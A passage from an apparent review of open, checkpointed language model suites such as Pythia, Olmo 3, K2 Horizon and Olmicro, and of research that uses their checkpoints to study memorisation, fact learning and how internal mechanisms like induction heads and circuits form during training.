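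- Some of the original models may have been the wrong ones for the comparison. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, the address for this model held one trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026. The unsigned note traces the study's results for the original 14- and 31-million-parameter models to deduplicated versions, whereas the new seeds used the standard Pile. Agreement between seeds at those two sizes may therefore partly reflect different data. The outliers at 410 million are not affected.

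Little public material exists for repeating this work with larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier study that trained ten seven-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but its checkpoints are not public.

New runs can also fill gaps between checkpoints. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so researchers cannot trace a change that starts and finishes there. In *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide a new run of the 160-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. Its loss differed from the original's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. The new checkpoints show how such a model can develop early in training, but not exactly what happened in the original run.

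### From LLM360 to Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon

EleutherAI lists Ai2's first OLMo and two models from LLM360, Amber and K2-65B, among the projects that Pythia inspired. LLM360, which started in 2023, publishes detailed records of how individual models were made rather than building a family of models for comparison.

The 70-billion-parameter *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, is a recent model in this line. Its developers call it "360-open", which they define as publishing the data from every stage, the training logs and the settings as well as the parameters. The definition accepts an exact recipe for the pretraining corpus in place of the corpus itself. A recipe would not be enough to rebuild a batch, but the developers published the data for this model. LLM360's *K2-V2* page links to separate datasets for pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning,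 along with the training code.

Olmo 3 extends the record of checkpoints and data to include reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues use the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make a model. Ai2 developed three branches from base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning. Ai2 made the third branch, the RL Zero models, by applying reinforcement learning straight to the 7-billion-parameter base model, with separate datasets and checkpoints for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat.

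The branches help researchers work out where a behaviour came from. Suppose a Think model habitually checks its answers twice. If the habit first appears after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage are the likely cause. If it also appears in an RL Zero model, those examples cannot be necessary for it. But this would not prove that reinforcement learning created the habit. Olmo 3's mid-training data already contained written-out reasoning, as Nathan Lambert of Ai2 notes in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025), so a researcher would have to test the base model too.

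In December 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think, made by continuing the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Ai2 reported gains of more than five points on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, and more than four on ZebraLogic. The extra training made further passes over the same reinforcement-learning dataset, and Spiesberger and colleagues found about half of ZebraLogic word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Some of the ZebraLogic gain may therefore have come from repeating the test questions, a possible cause that checkpoints alone would not reveal.

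IFM's K2 Horizon is much larger. When IFM launched its six models on 3 September 2026, the institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release included training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The cards published with the models show that the release was less complete than this:

- For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* lists only the final checkpoint as released, with the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code to follow. *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* gives the same position for the 36-billion-parameter model.
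- The 32-billion-parameter model came out before its training was complete. *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* describes a checkpoint from the first stage of final training.
- For the seven-billion-parameter model, IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* describes the intermediate checkpoints as already released.

If IFM delivers the rest, researchers will be able to follow training in a model more than 30 times the size of the largest Pythia. Comparisons across the family will still be harder than with Pythia. The 375- and 36-billion-parameter models use only about 23 and 4 billion parameters per token, while the 7- and 32-billion ones use all of theirs. MBZUAI, the university that hosts IFM, also notes that the 0.9-billion-parameter model has a smaller vocabulary than the others. This can split the same sentence into different tokens, so researchers cannot directly compare the model's loss per token with that of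 the larger models.

Ettinger and colleagues also name Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as base models with public data, code and parameters. These alone are not enough to determine what a model had processed at a given training step.

### Olmicro as a successor to Pythia

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to update Pythia's approach. *Introducing Olmicro* identifies two weaknesses in the older suite. Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, so researchers cannot use it to study how a model learns to answer such questions. It also handles only 2,048 tokens at a time, which rules out work on long documents. Pythia's training recipe is dated in other ways too, as it uses relatively little text for the larger models and has no mid-training.

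Olmicro's five base models have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each goes through pretraining, mid-training and training on long documents, after which it can handle about 64,000 tokens at once. According to Ai2, even the smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. The release has 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across all sizes and stages, mostly 1,000 steps apart. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight current GPUs, so a university group could plausibly train it several times with different seeds.

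Olmicro's newer recipe also makes it harder to check results from Pythia. All of Pythia's layers use attention, which lets the model draw on any earlier token in its input. In Olmicro, 80% of the layers are recurrent and instead carry forward a running summary of the text. If a finding from Pythia does not hold in Olmicro, the cause could be the architecture, the data or the longer training.

The table compares the suites. Dashes mark details that remain unconfirmed.

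| | Pythia | PolyPythias | Olmo 3 | K2 Horizon | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8, from 70M to 12B (14M and 31M added later) | 5, from 14M to 410M | 7B and 32B | 6, up to 375B | 5, from 275M to 2.7B |
| Pretraining tokens | 300 billion at every size | 300 billion at every size | Up to 5.9 trillion | — | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, rising with size |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | 154 per run | Released across the model flow | Released for the 7B at launch, promised for larger models | 1,707 in total |
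| Data public | Yes, including disputed books | Yes, including disputed books | Yes | Promised for the larger models at launch | Yes |
| Order recoverable | Yes, with the batch viewer | Yes, from shuffled data for each seed | — | — | — |
| Optimizer state | Final step online, others on request | — | — | — | Ai2 says that runs can be resumed |
| Pretraining runs per size | 1 on each dataset | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
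| Post-training stages | None | None | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | — | None (base models) |

In principle, anyone can rebuild a run's data order from public data and code if the code shuffles the data repeatably and the developers also publish the seed and settings. Pythia makes this easier because its developers documented the procedure and supplied a tool for it. However, according to EleutherAI's instructions, Pythia's optimizer state is online only for the final step because the files are so large. The unsigned note found that many earlier optimizer states have since appeared online, but nobody has shown that they reproduce the original run exactly.

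### Fixed and growing token budgets

Every Pythia model processed the same 300 billion tokens, while larger Olmicro models processed more text than smaller ones. These choices suit different questions:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 |
| Olmicro 275M | 423 billion | 1,500 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 5.07 trillion | 1,900 |

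The largest Olmicro model processed about twelve times as much text in pretraining as the smallest, and may have been trained on the same passages more often. If the largest finished model can recite more training passages than the smallest, the reason may therefore be this additional training rather than size. Pythia was built to compare models of different sizes trained on the same text, which the finished Olmicro models do not allow.

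A researcher could instead compare the finished 275-million-parameter model with a checkpoint of the 2.7-billion-parameter model taken after about 423 billion tokens. The larger model would be only about 8% of the way through pretraining, while the smaller one would have finished mid-training and long-document training. Using the smaller model's last pretraining checkpoint would exclude those later stages, but the larger model would still be early in pretraining. The two models would also need the same data order to have processed the same text. In Pythia, checkpoints with the same step number match in both text and progress through the run.

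Pythia's models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had far less text per parameter than the smallest. A difference between them may therefore reflect how thoroughly each was trained as well as its size. Text per parameter varies much less in Olmicro, which makes the suite better for predicting how a larger model trained in the same way would behave. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

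## What checkpoints show about memorised text and learned facts

Researchers can use saved checkpoints and a known data order to test whether a text's position in the training order affects how well the model retains it. Some studies track memorised sequences, which are training passages that a model reproduces word for word when given their beginning. Others track facts, which a model can learn from many differently worded texts.

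### Pythia's test of training order

Pythia's developers expected models to memorise text seen late in training more than text seen early, because a model has less time to combine recent text with everything else it has learned. If they were right, a developer could make a model less likely to memorise sensitive passages by placing them early in training.

To check this, Biderman and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of every 2,048-token training sequence, about 3% of each. They prompted the 12-billion-parameter model with the first 32 and tested whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They chose these lengths largely arbitrarily, since testing every reasonable pair of lengths would have taken about as much compute as retraining the models.

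They then split the sequences, in training order, into groups of 512 and counted the memorised ones in each group. They compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events fall in an interval when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ per group, the probability of finding exactly k memorised sequences is:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

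Suppose groups contain an average of 2 memorised sequences. The formula predicts that 13.5% of groups contain none and 1.7% contain six or more. If the average is instead 1 in the first half of the run and 3 in the second, the overall average is still 2, but about 21% of groups contain none and 4.2% contain six or more. So if position in the run strongly affected memorisation, the counts would vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

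The real counts fitted the distribution extremely well for both the model trained on the standard Pile and the one trained on the deduplicated version. The developers concluded that training order has little impact on memorisation, so moving a passage to the start or end of the run will not prevent the model from memorising it. They still suggested placing sensitive text early, to give developers more time to notice if the model has memorised it.

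However, this test can easily miss a small effect. If the average rose only from 1.9 in the first half to 2.1 in the second, the share of empty groups would go from 13.5% to 13.6%. The comparison also ignores the order of the groups, so rearranging them would not change the result.

### Memorisation as a difference in differences

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorisation as the influence of a training sequence on how well the model predicts that sequence. Instead of retraining the model without the sequence, they use sequences kept out of training to estimate how well it would have predicted the sequence if it hadn't trained on it.

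The method, difference in differences, comes from econometrics. The invented scores below are average log-likelihoods, where a log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a whole sequence. Higher scores are better.

| | Just before training on the group | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences in the training group | −100 | −94 | +6 |
| Held-out sequences | −102 | −98 | +4 |

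The model improved by 4 on text it never trained on, so general progress probably accounts for 4 of the 6 points gained by the training group. The remaining 2 points are the estimate of memorisation:

memorisation = change for trained sequences − change for held-out sequences

Comparing only the later scores, −94 and −98, would give 4, which would be too high because the training group was already 2 points easier to predict.

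The estimate is causal if two assumptions hold. The first is that, without training on the group, the model's scores on both sets of sequences would have changed by the same amount on average. The second is that training on the group has no effect before it happens. Duplicated text can create misleading patterns, so Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models released as deduplicated. The method gives an average for each group, so it cannot show whether the model memorised a particular sequence.

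They sampled 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 steps and scored them at 96 checkpoints, up to step 95,000, near the end of the first pass through the data. They found three patterns:

- The immediate effect of training on a group was generally larger early in the run and tended to follow the learning rate.
- Part of the effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the 70-million-parameter model had no detectable lasting effect.
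- At step 95,000, the most recent groups had the strongest effect, while many earlier groups had none that the method could detect.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate explains both the strong immediate effect and the later forgetting, because large updates store new information but also overwrite the old. Their evidence is only a correlation, and since the learning rate changes during training, its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes.

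### Whether the two results conflict

The two measurements are compatible, but the Pythia team's broader conclusion that order hardly matters has not held up. Their test counts a sequence as memorised only if the model gets all 32 tokens right. Lesci and colleagues measure average changes in probability, including for sequences the model is far from reciting. Recent text can therefore become slightly more probable without the model being able to recite many more passages exactly. The recitation test also counts passages that the model could have completed without training on them, a baseline that difference in differences is meant to subtract.

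A later study supports a small effect of training order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the likelihoods of training sequences under each model with their positions in the training run. They used up to a million 64-token sequences from each of five training sets, covering Pythia and three generations of OLMo. Later sequences tended to have higher likelihoods, but the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

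The developers had shuffled the data, so the correlation between position and likelihood can't be explained by later text being systematically easier. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained in a different order also showed almost no correlation with the order being tested. Together, these facts are good evidence that training order itself has an effect. But the effect is so small that knowing a passage's position barely helps predict whether the model memorised it, and Pythia's Poisson test could easily have missed it.

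Traces of the order in which a model saw its training data can last a long time. The first OLMo's likelihoods still reflected the data order of its first pass after another 544 billion tokens of training.

*Hubble* (2025), which trained models on text containing planted passages, also found that the models recalled passages planted late in training better than those planted early. In *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), Pythia's lead author and her co-authors accept that later work has confirmed the original hypothesis and overturned the finding that training order made no difference.

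### Predicting which sequences a model will memorise

Before an expensive training run, a developer might want to know whether the model will memorise a private document. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested two cheaper ways to predict what the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise, using either a smaller, fully trained model or an early checkpoint of the large one.

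They used the same 32-token test and reported precision and recall. Precision is the share of the lower-compute model's memorised sequences that the final model also memorised. Recall is the share of the final model's memorised sequences that the lower-compute model also memorised. The compute figures below are approximate and assume that compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens.

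| Model used for the prediction | Compute compared with the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12B checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

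If a model trained with less compute has memorised a sequence, the large model will probably memorise it too. But a developer worried about private data needs to know what the large model won't memorise, and the other model's failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence of that. Even the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model failed to memorise nearly half the sequences that the largest model memorised. An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

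Lesci and colleagues are more optimistic about prediction across sizes. They found that the 410-million-parameter model's pattern of memorisation predicts the 12-billion-parameter model's well. But their task is easier, because they predict how average memorisation rises and fades during training rather than which sequences a model memorises. In the recitation test, the 410-million-parameter model identified only 40.1% of the sequences that the largest model memorised.

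There may be early signals other than recitation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) also studies Pythia's checkpoints, using 128 sequences for each model. The finished model had memorised half of them, split equally between text that occurs more than five times in the training data and rarer text. The other half were sequences of similar frequency that the model had not memorised.

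In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on the common memorised sequences fell below that of the comparison groups by step 256, and the loss on the rare ones did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss identified memorised sequences with 84.4% accuracy. Adding measures calculated from gradients raised this to 90.6%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 77.3% and 88.3%.

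The early difference must mostly come from something other than memorisation of the rare sequences, because the model had probably not seen most of them by step 1,000. A sequence that occurs once in a shuffled run has only about a 0.7% chance of appearing that early, and one that occurs five times has about a 3% chance. Perhaps these sequences were easier to predict in general, or resembled text that the model had already processed.

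The accuracy figures also come from samples in which half the sequences were memorised, and real corpora are much less balanced. If 1% of sequences were memorised, a classifier that was right 90% of the time on both memorised and non-memorised sequences would make many false identifications. Among 10,000 sequences, it would flag 90 of the 100 memorised ones and 990 others, so only one in twelve flagged sequences would be memorised.

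Eichin and colleagues also offer a possible reason why some passages need to be repeated. They simulated training updates at different checkpoints and found that updates from other text tended to undo the model's predictions of memorised sequences that occurred often, but had little average effect on its predictions of the rarer ones. Frequent passages may therefore need repetition to stay memorised, whereas the rare passages that a model memorises may be unusually easy to retain. The simulations left out one part of the optimizer's calculation and estimated another, so they only approximate the real updates.

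Whether a sequence counts as memorised can vary between test runs and between checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce about 10–20% of the sequences they sampled from the earlier study's list of memorised text. Usually only a small fraction of tokens differed, which they attribute to small numerical differences between computer systems. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested OLMo 2 on 1,000 sequences selected using one checkpoint. The share the model could recite varied between checkpoints and peaked at the one used for selection. Selecting sequences at one checkpoint can therefore make memorisation look stronger there than at other checkpoints.

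Biderman, Khan and colleagues still describe predicting which specific sequences a large model will memorise as an open problem.

### How often a term occurs and how well a model answers

Facts are harder to track than memorised passages because the same fact can appear in many forms. Pythia's developers dealt with this by counting relevant terms in the data each checkpoint had processed and comparing the counts with the model's accuracy.

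They asked the models to add or multiply a number from 0 to 99 and a number from 1 to 50. They averaged the accuracy over all questions with the same first number and compared it with how often that number occurred in the data. They also used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each question, they counted the training sequences that contained all the important names and terms from both the question and its answer. The models saw four worked examples before each question, and their answers had to match an accepted one exactly.

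In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with term frequency after step 65,000. The correlation was largely absent from smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent and least frequent tenths of numbers also grew as training continued.

Small models may show no correlation between accuracy and frequency because their accuracy was too low to vary much. Models below a billion parameters rarely answered correctly at any point, even with up to 16 examples in the prompt. This would be a simpler explanation than that of Biderman and colleagues, who describe the correlation as an emergent property of larger models.

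As with the counts of drug names in Olmo 3's data, this is only a correlation. For instance, small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply.

The result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model may have another problem. The frequency study used the models labelled as deduplicated, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that the public model of this size and label was trained on the standard Pile. If the frequency study used that model, its term counts came from the wrong corpus. This would not affect the results for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models.

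### How OLMo gained and forgot invented facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added new facts to the training data. They resumed training from checkpoints of the first OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, restoring the optimizer state and continuing with the original data. The checkpoints came from the early, middle and late stages of pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

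They then replaced small parts of some batches with passages about invented people, places and events. One passage described a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them earlier. Some models received the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. Others received ten paraphrases of it at the same intervals, and others received a single copy.

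After each update, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a missing phrase in three kinds of sentence. The first kind came directly from the passage, the second was a paraphrase, and the third required the model to combine information from several sentences.

The probability rose soon after the model trained on a passage, then declined once training returned to other text. The effect took several steps to peak because the optimizer's running averages carry part of each gradient into later updates. The researchers therefore recorded the highest value within 50 steps of each exposure. They calculated how much of the gain remained as:

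share retained = (later score − original score) / (peak score − original score)

The scores are log-probabilities, and the peak is the one after the last exposure. If a score rises from −8 to −5 and later falls to −7, the model has retained one third of the gain.

The share retained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, so each doubling of the elapsed steps removed about the same share of the original gain. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula they fit describes logarithmic decline.

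Several conditions changed how much the model learned or how quickly it forgot:

- **Model size:** The seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter model.
- **Stage of training:** Later checkpoints did not gain significantly more from each exposure than earlier ones.
- **Wording:** Repeating an identical passage produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrasing it, even when the test sentence was itself a paraphrase. But the gain from identical copies faded faster in seven of nine comparisons for the larger model, and the two methods ended at similar levels.
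- **Batch size:** Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 increased the immediate gain but made forgetting faster.

The experiment also supports part of Lesci and colleagues' explanation for forgetting. The late OLMo checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly than the two earlier checkpoints, but the difference disappeared when the researchers trained all three at the same constant learning rate. The lower learning rate late in training therefore seems to have slowed the forgetting.

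Evidence is less consistent on how readily a model absorbs new text at different stages of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite work in which models memorised text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training. Chang and colleagues instead measured how much the probability of a fact rises, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other.

Chang and colleagues use their findings to explain why models answer questions about rare facts poorly. If a fact reappears before the model has lost the gain from the previous exposure, the gains can build up until the correct answer becomes the most likely one. Rare facts may reappear so far apart that the model loses each gain before the next exposure. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the "learnability threshold".

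This could help explain why Pythia's accuracy correlates with term frequency. It could also explain why the correlation appeared only after step 65,000, because the correct answer's probability can rise gradually for a long time before the model starts giving that answer. However, nobody has shown that this caused the change in Pythia.

The threshold is also an extrapolation. Chang and colleagues observed the gains and the forgetting directly, but repeated facts only at intervals of 100 steps. They estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting curves to the point where none of the gain would remain, and they caution that the real value probably varies between facts. A real fact may also benefit from related text between its appearances, which the invented facts mostly lacked.

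## How internal mechanisms form during training

Studies of memorised text and facts compare a model's outputs across checkpoints. Researchers can also examine the components inside each checkpoint. They can work out what a component does by studying the finished model. Checkpoints also show when it appeared, what appeared with it and whether the model's behaviour changed at the same time.

### Induction heads

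The best-known example is the induction head, a kind of attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Each attention layer has several heads, which select earlier tokens and copy information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how induction heads form in 34 models.

Suppose the input is "plum seven grey plum":

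1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The position of "seven" now carries the information that "plum" came before it.
2. At the second "plum", the induction head compares the current token with this added information. It gives most weight to the position that followed the first "plum", which is "seven".
3. The head copies "seven" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

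This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs at least two attention layers, because the second step uses the result of the first.

Induction heads should therefore make text easier to predict as a passage gets longer and offers more to copy. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning and measured it as:

in-context learning = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

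In models with more than one layer, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By about 5 billion tokens the difference had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in its curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

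The models' new mistakes also fitted the mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at predicting the name "Dursleys" when it recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Matching dates are only correlational evidence, so the researchers also ran two kinds of experiment:

- They changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.
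- They removed individual heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

The second experiment is the stronger evidence, but it did not include the large models. For those, the researchers had only correlational evidence from about 15 points in training. They acknowledged that large models might be learning to combine layers at this stage, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

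Later studies of small models support the causal account. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simple model's training in terms of 19 quantities, three of which together form an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the model learned in much the same way, and the head formed slightly sooner.

A component's role can also change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output barely affected the finished model, whose accuracy stayed at 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints those heads had contributed directly to the predictions, which studying only the finished model would not have shown.

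### Circuits across Pythia's checkpoints

A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
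|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete "When Ann and Tom arrived, Ann gave a book to" with "Tom" |
| Gendered pronouns | Choose "he" or "she" to match a name |
| Greater-than | Give a war that began in 1732 a later end year |
| Subject–verb agreement | Follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" |

For each task, researchers used gradients to estimate how important each connection was and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test the set, they replaced the activity in all other connections with activity from a contrasting input.

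In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the models became able to do the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the name task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models improved at that task. Larger models did not always learn faster. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned the name task at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the models in between.

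Individual heads later changed roles, but performance on the tasks remained stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as numbers and days, lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer began to perform it.

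Tigges and colleagues examined the name task more closely to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. The finished circuit has three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the other name and makes the repeated one less likely. Each step generally accounted for more than half of the effect they measured at that point in the circuit, and these shares stayed fairly steady while individual heads joined or left the circuit.

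This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted once it had formed. But the researchers derived their measures from the finished circuit and applied them only to checkpoints that already had every type of head, so the results provide little evidence about how the algorithm formed. The researchers also did not run this check on the other three tasks.

### Following features with crosscoders

Features are harder to follow across checkpoints than attention heads. Researchers can find the same attention head at every checkpoint because its place in the network is fixed. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to some pattern in the text, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each internal vector from a few of them. If researchers train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 12 in one may be unrelated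 to feature 12 in the next.

A dictionary from one checkpoint can also fail on another, because the directions move during training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A dictionary explained 91% of the variation in internal vectors at step 3,000, but at step 143,000 it did worse than guessing the average vector. After the researchers rotated the vectors to line up, it explained 73%.

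A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

feature strengths = ReLU(sum over checkpoints of encoder × internal vector, plus a bias)

rebuilt vector at one checkpoint = that checkpoint's decoder × feature strengths, plus a bias

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vectors while penalising the use of many features. Each feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint but has a separate decoder vector at each one. If the decoder vector has lengths of 0, 2 and 3 at three checkpoints, the feature appeared after the first. Lengths of 3, 2 and 0 mean the feature vanished, and a steady length with a changing direction means it rotated.

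In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used this method to study subject–verb agreement in one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They estimated how much removing each feature would affect the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.

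Pythia's accuracy on these tests rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but its features kept changing. A detector for the word ending "-ans" had over half of its effect at 1 billion tokens and 15% at 286 billion. A detector for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last of the three checkpoints. In BLOOM, which is multilingual, features shared between languages replaced some that were specific to one language.

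A model can therefore keep the same score while changing how it produces its answers. But these findings come from one middle layer of each model and from features the researchers labelled by hand. The researchers also approximated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature, and they note that this does not guarantee the effects are causal.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders to follow features during training, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They found that most features began to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones formed later. They describe an early phase in which the model learns the statistics of text and a later one in which it learns features.

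### When a model encodes an answer before giving it

A model's outputs can also be misleading about when it learned something. In the last step of producing an output, the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final internal vector and that token's row in a matrix called the readout. A token's score can therefore rise during training because the internal vector improved, the row changed, or both.

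*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the internal vector whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance level. Probes that used only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. The internal vector therefore contained the information before the model could express it, although a successful probe does not show that the model was using it.

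He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the readout's parameters at 32 checkpoints. Pythia's readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. Olmo 2 7B showed a similar early peak in change, but it was not statistically significant.

This is close to when induction heads form, which makes it harder to tell when in-context learning emerges. Researchers can identify an induction head by the tokens it attends to, without using the readout. But they measure in-context learning from the loss, so when it appears to emerge may depend partly on the readout.

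### False-belief reasoning in Olmo 2

Checkpoints can also show that a single test score combines different behaviours. In a false-belief test, one character puts an object somewhere, another moves it, and the model must predict where the first character will look for it. The correct answer is the original place if the first character did not see the move, and the new place if they did.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave Olmo 2 models 192 versions of this test. Some versions ended with what the character "thinks", and others with an action, such as going to get the object. These are the models' scores at the end of pretraining:

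| Character | Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the move | Action | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Did not see the move | "Thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Saw the move | Action | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Saw the move | "Thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model correctly chose the original place in 94% of cases when the character had missed the move. But it also chose the original place in 81% of cases when the character had seen the move, so it was right in only 19% of those and was mostly responding to the verb. With the action wording, the largest model chose the original place in 83% of cases when the character had missed the move and 25% when the character had seen it, so that model did respond to what the character had seen.

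This pattern developed during pretraining. Olmo 2 passed 80% on a grammar benchmark after 0.05% of its training tokens, but scored above chance on false-belief cases only after 12.5%. That is 250 times as much text, although the paper gives the ratio as about 25. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training then improved the smaller models' false-belief scores. Post-training did little to improve scores on the cases in which the character saw the move, and it clearly lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score.

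The researchers also tested the effect of "thinks" directly in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. They calculated the average difference between its internal vectors for the two wordings and added it to the vectors for action questions. Accuracy rose when the character had missed the move and fell when the character had seen it. This is causal evidence that the model's internal representation of the wording affects its answer.

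Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same scenarios and added factual questions, such as where the object was at the end. Models generally learned to answer these before questions about the characters' beliefs. The character who moved the object always knew where it was, but even the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model wrongly changed its answer about that character's belief depending on what the other character had seen.

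Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size they tested stayed at chance on a false-belief task, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models improved late in pretraining. They conclude that success requires both a large enough model and enough training text. The two suites also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

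### Changes between checkpoints

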